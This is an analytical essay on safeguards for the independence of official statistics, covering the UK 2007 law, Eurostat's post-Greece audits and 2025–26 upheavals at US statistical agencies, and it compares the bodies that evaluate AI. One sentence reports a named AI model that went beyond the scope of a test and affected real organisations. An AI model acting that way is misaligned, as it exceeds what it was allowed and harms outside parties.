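Statistical offices must keep data about individual people and firms confidential and use them only for statistics, partly because the offices need accurate answers. A shopkeeper who thinks the tax office will see a survey form has a good reason to understate sales.

Many countries also fix release dates and limit early access to figures, though the principles mention neither. A minister who can choose the date can hold back a bad unemployment figure until after an election, so statistical offices publish a release calendar months ahead. People who see a figure early can prepare excuses, press for changes or trade on it. On 1 June 2018 President Trump, who had already seen the monthly jobs figures, tweeted about an hour before their release that he was looking forward to them. Bond yields rose immediately because traders guessed, correctly, that the figures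 were good.

The principles are not binding. They were thirteen years old when Argentina's government took control of its price index.

Britain put several of these protections into law in 2007. Until then, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) had been accountable to the Chancellor, the finance minister, according to HM Treasury's official notes on the law, *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007*. The Act put the ONS under a board, now called the UK Statistics Authority, that operates at arm's length from ministers. Most of the board's members come from outside the office and serve terms of one to five years.

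The board writes a code of practice and checks official figures against it. The National Statistician runs production, and the outside members appoint a separate Head of Assessment to run the checks. If the board wants to assess a department's figures, the minister must publish a reply and give reasons for any refusal. Anyone at the board who wrongly discloses personal information commits a crime.

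Ministers kept the power to set the rules for early access to statistics by order, and the UK Statistics Authority only checks whether departments follow them (UK Statistics Authority, *Pre-release access*). A parliamentary committee asked the government to let the Authority set the rules as well, and to let as few people as possible see figures a few hours ahead (Civil Service World, *PASC calls for legislation to control pre-release access to statistics*). In 2017 the ONS stopped giving ministers early access to its own figures, but other departments could continue.

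Legal power to collect data addresses a problem that independence does not, which is that people may not answer. British firms must complete official business surveys, but households don't have to answer the Labour Force Survey. By 2023 only about 17% of households were responding, and the ONS had to suspend its survey-based unemployment estimates for several months.

### Eurostat's audits after the Greek crisis

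Before 2010 Eurostat could question a country's deficit figures but had no general right to see the accounts behind them. When the European Commission proposed new powers, it noted that Eurostat's inspection visits could deal only with statistical matters. Eurostat had made such visits to just one country since the previous reform in 2005. The misreported Greek figures made these limits hard to defend.

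*Council Regulation (EU) No 679/2010* (Council of the European Union, 2010) gave Eurostat access to the accounts of central, state and local government bodies during these visits. *Commission Delegated Decision* (European Commission, 2012) set out how the Commission could carry out on-site inspections when it had serious reason to suspect manipulation. The Commission could then recommend a fine of up to 0.2% of the country's GDP (European Commission, 2015).

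Spain was the first country to pay such a fine. The European Parliament's *Economic governance*, a summary of the case, records that Eurostat validated and published Spain's figures on 23 April 2012 after its usual checks. On 17 May, Spain's own statisticians reported that regional governments had spent about €4.5 billion (0.4% of GDP) more than the figures showed. Eurostat visited, then opened a formal investigation into the region of Valencia. The Council of the European Union (2015) fined Spain €18.93 million, less than a hundredth of the maximum.

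Eurostat's routine check therefore missed the error, and the new powers became useful only after Spain's statisticians reported it. An outside auditor depends a good deal on people willing to report errors, and Greece had charged Andreas Georgiou with a crime after his office corrected the country's figures.

### The United States in 2025 and 2026

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said the figures were rigged. The law gives commissioners a four-year term but lets the president remove them sooner.

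Trump first chose E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, as the next commissioner, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans opposed it. In August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined the bureau in 2015 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). The need for Senate approval seems to have protected the bureau better than the commissioner's fixed term did, although the bureau had no permanent head for a year.

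The loss of staff may do more lasting harm than the dismissal. *2026 Midyear Update*, a report for the American Statistical Association (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), found that 11 of the 13 main federal statistical agencies had lost between 14% and 88% of their staff since 2024. It had no data for the other two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics shrank from 2,321 employees to 1,846, and a third of its 36 leadership posts were vacant in July 2026. The National Center for Education Statistics shrank from about 100 employees to 12.

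Congress mostly kept the agencies' budgets level in cash terms, but that did not guarantee they could spend the money. Congress appropriated $315 million for the education centre in 2025. By the spring of 2026, officials had agreed to let it spend only $154 million.

The Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, also took decisions away from its statisticians. In June 2026 it banned them from adding small random changes to published data to protect people's privacy. They can still merge categories or leave figures out, but both methods hide detail, so there may be fewer statistics about small towns and minority groups. Under the UN principles, statisticians would choose the method, whatever the merits of the old one.

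On 19 August the department revised its scientific integrity policy without announcing the change. According to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026), the revision removed a statement that findings must not be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". Wolfers (2026), in *The Sentence That Used to Protect American Statistics*, counted ten mentions of "inappropriate influence" and four of "political interference" in the old policy, and none of either in the new one.

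Wolfers, an economist, concludes that the government may now suppress inconvenient findings. That is probably an overstatement for the statistical agencies, because a separate federal regulation, the Trust Regulation, still requires their data to be impartial and free from undue influence, and a department can't cancel it by rewriting its own policy. But the department has been willing to choose privacy methods for its statisticians, which suggests that it may give the regulation little attention.

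The revised policy does not apply to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is part of the Labor Department. It would apply if the bureau moved to the Commerce Department, as the administration has proposed.

### Weakened safeguards and false figures

None of this shows that American economic figures are false. Wolfers (2026), in *The Rules Changed. The Numbers Didn’t*, finds no evidence that the agencies have faked their regular statistics. The one exception Wolfers names is a Census Bureau report from August 2026, which claimed that 24,000 noncitizens had voted in the 2020 election. The report listed no authors and described no methods, and a former director of the bureau told NPR that career experts had not taken part. Those are good reasons to distrust the report, but they give little reason to distrust the monthly retail sales figures, which career staff produce by published methods.

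The labour bureau's behaviour after the dismissal is also fairly strong evidence that its figures are honest. Five weeks later it reported that the economy had added only 22,000 jobs in August, and it revised its June estimate to a loss of 13,000, the first monthly loss since 2020. Staff trying to please the president would hardly have published either figure. The jobs count would also be hard to fake for long, because the bureau corrects it every year using unemployment insurance records that employers file with the states.

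Official figures can become less accurate even when the people producing them are honest. The monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate had a response rate of about 90% in the early 2010s. Pierson and colleagues report a record low of 64% in November 2025. If the number of households in the sample stays the same, that drop multiplies the random error by √(90/64), an increase of about 19%. The larger worry is that people who don't answer may differ from those who do.

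The November figure partly reflects the government shutdown that had just ended. The shutdown also prevented the October survey, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that month. Anyone applying a rule that uses a three-month average has to work around the gap, even though nobody falsified anything.

The agencies have mostly kept to their release schedules, according to Pierson and colleagues. But some have published less. The Bureau of Economic Analysis stopped regularly producing separate accounts for tourism, the arts, small business and the marine economy, and state figures on job openings will appear yearly instead of monthly. These cuts are easy to see, unlike the loss of an experienced statistician who would have noticed a mistake.

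### The estimate of $25 per budget dollar

*The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) uses McEntarfer's dismissal to estimate what trust in official figures is worth. It starts with an index of economic policy uncertainty that counts newspaper articles containing certain terms. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before the dismissal and 378.0 in the week after.

Uncertainty could also have risen that day because the bureau made large downward revisions and because Adriana Kugler announced she was leaving the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The economists used employment reports since 1985 to estimate how much revisions of that size normally move the index, and subtracted this effect, which left an increase of 118.4 points. They then searched Google News for articles from the week after the dismissal that mentioned uncertainty. Of the 253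 articles, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the bureau, so the economists attributed 18.6% of the remaining increase, or 22 points, to the dismissal.

The last step was to convert those points into money. Earlier research had found that a 90-point rise lasting a month goes with a 1.1% fall in industrial production. Bloom and colleagues assumed that GDP would respond in the same way and that a rise lasting a week would have 12/52 of the effect:

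22/90 × 1.1% × 12/52 ≈ 0.062% of GDP

With GDP at about $31.1 trillion, the loss is $19.3 billion. That is about 27 times the bureau's budget of $704 million, a ratio the paper rounds to "about $25 for every $1".

This ratio compares the damage from one event with a year's spending. It doesn't show that another dollar for the bureau would produce $25 in benefits, and the president could have caused the same damage without changing the budget.

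The $19.3 billion estimate is also very uncertain. An alternative method counts articles that name McEntarfer or Kugler and attributes 70% of the increase to the dismissal, which raises the loss to $73 billion. The newspaper index measures what journalists wrote about, and a dismissal may get heavy coverage without changing many investment plans. Industrial production usually swings more than GDP, so treating the two alike probably overstates the loss. The calculation also applies the percentage to a full year of GDP, though nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

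Bloom and colleagues think their estimate is conservative, because people lost only some of their trust and the bureau's data have many other uses. They say an error of 0.1 percentage points in the consumer price index could cost pensioners or the Treasury about $1 billion. They may be right that the true value is higher, but the evidence from one week in August can't establish that. One of them, Erica Groshen, is a former head of the bureau, and they thank McEntarfer for comments on the paper.

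The estimate also leaves out how trust affects the data. Pierson and colleagues report that only 38% of farmers answered a March 2026 government survey about their planting plans, down from 44% the year before. A senior agricultural statistician blamed a growing lack of trust between farmers and the agency.

### The bodies that measure AI

No organisation that measures AI has protections like those in Britain's 2007 law. The table compares three government bodies, one international organisation and three private groups.

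| Body | Legal access to models | Funding | What it publishes | Main threat to its independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None of its own; voluntary agreements | US government, about $10 million a year | Some evaluations, including of Chinese models | Part of the Commerce Department |
| UK AI Security Institute | None; voluntary agreements | UK government, about £66 million a year | Research, testing software and some results | Part of a ministry; relies on developers' goodwill |
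| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and test models | EU budget | Guidance and a list of models with systemic risk | Part of the Commission; also enforces the law |
| OECD | None | Mainly member governments | Capability ratings and how experts reached them | Answers to member governments |
| Epoch AI | None | Mostly grants, plus commissioned work | Data, estimates and methods | Some money from AI developers |
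| METR | None; negotiates with developers | Donations | Time horizons and reviews, some with redactions | Developers can withdraw access |
| Artificial Analysis | None; mostly tests public models | Investors and customers | Rankings and methods | Sells services to companies it ranks |

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which belongs to the Commerce Department, so the revised integrity policy also covers CAISI. The Trust Regulation does not cover it, because CAISI is not a recognised statistical agency. The missing sentences may therefore matter more for AI evaluations than for GDP.

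In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than leading American ones. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the announcement to declare that American AI was dominant. The findings may well have been right, but they would have been easier to trust if CAISI had published them on a date set in advance, without a politician's comment attached.

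The UK institute has more money and a longer public record of testing, but it is also part of a government department and has no legal right to see a model. It has not always named developers. In May 2024 it published results for five models identified only by colours, but by August 2026 it had reported that a named Anthropic model went beyond the scope of a test and affected real organisations.

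The EU AI Office has by far the strongest legal rights of access. It can ask a provider for documents and, if those are not enough, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request the source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act does not require the office to publish its test results, and its staff work for the Commission, which also has to consider European companies' complaints about the cost of regulation. EU law guarantees the professional independence of Eurostat, which is also part of the Commission, but gives the AI Office no comparable guarantee.

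The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators rate AI from 1 to 5 in nine areas, including language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction, vision and the handling of physical objects. Level 5 means AI can match the full range of human ability in that area. The first ratings were all 2 or 3. More than 50 experts, mainly in computer science and psychology, worked on the indicators over about five years, using published test results and their own judgement.

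These ratings would be hard for a developer to game because no single test determines them. They also cover abilities that benchmark indices tend to leave out, such as social interaction and robotics. But each level covers such a wide range that AI can improve a great deal without moving up. The first ratings described systems available in November 2024, seven months before publication. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it more than triples in that time. The indicators are better suited to planning school curricula than to deciding whether a company may release a model next week.

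Among the private groups, Epoch AI shows why funding needs to be disclosed. OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the questions and answers. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch admitted it should have been more open and set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. OpenAI said it had not trained on the problems, but outsiders could not verify this.

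METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though the companies have given it free use of their models. Artificial Analysis says companies can't pay for a place in its public rankings. Both policies help, but either group could change its policy at any time.

None of the seven has a release calendar like a statistical office's, and no law protects the heads of the three government bodies from dismissal. The private groups publish their methods, often in more detail than the government bodies do.

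### A public measurement body

In 2021 Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build their own capacity to track what AI systems can do, so they would depend less on companies for information. The Benchmark Ceiling argues that companies will spend too little on good tests because everyone shares the benefit, and this argument also supports public funding. CAISI's budget is about one-seventieth of the labour bureau's.

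In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, promised a law that would put the country's AI institute at arm's length from ministers and make developers' testing agreements binding. The government had not introduced the bill by the end of 2025. Transformer reported this month that the frontier AI bills before the US Congress would instead put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The regulator would have legal powers but would answer to a department that has just deleted its ban on political interference.

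Two other efforts are more modest. A bill introduced in the US Senate in November 2025 would make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish totals. The United Nations has created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI, but the panel can't require anyone to hand over data.

Confidentiality is harder to arrange for AI than for prices or jobs. A statistical office can promise secrecy because the public needs only totals, but a safety regulator needs to know about a particular company's model. The UN principles require that data collected from individual respondents be used only for statistics. A body that both measures and enforces can't promise this, so developers, like a shopkeeper who fears the tax office, have reason to be guarded.

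One answer is to have a statistical body collect records in confidence and a separate regulator use its own powers to test individual models. But even totals could reveal individual companies' figures, because there are so few leading developers. If a published total covers only two companies, either can subtract its own figure to find the other's. Statistical offices normally withhold such totals, and a statistical body for AI might have to withhold many of its most useful ones.

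### The case for several producers

Some of the best checks on economic statistics have come from outside the official system, such as the online prices used to check Argentina's official inflation figures. A government that controls the only measurement body can bias every figure at once, whereas several producers with different funders are less likely to fail together. Outside producers can also try new measures quickly. A statistical office might have taken years to approve METR's time horizon or Epoch's capability index.

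Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed going further by having governments license private regulators, which would compete for AI companies' business. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the result. Agencies gave top ratings to many securities that soon failed. Groups that developers don't pay avoid this problem, but they need another source of money.

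Even if the testers are honest, a company can quote whichever result suits it. Suppose five groups test a model and each makes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the five scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average. The middle score has no such bias, and its typical error is only about 1.6 points. A legal trigger could therefore use the middle score from testers chosen in advance. This would stop a company from picking the best result, but it wouldn't correct an error that all five share, such as one caused by leaked questions.

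Testers can check one another's results only on models they can all use, which excludes most unreleased models. Even the EU's legal powers mainly cover models offered in Europe.
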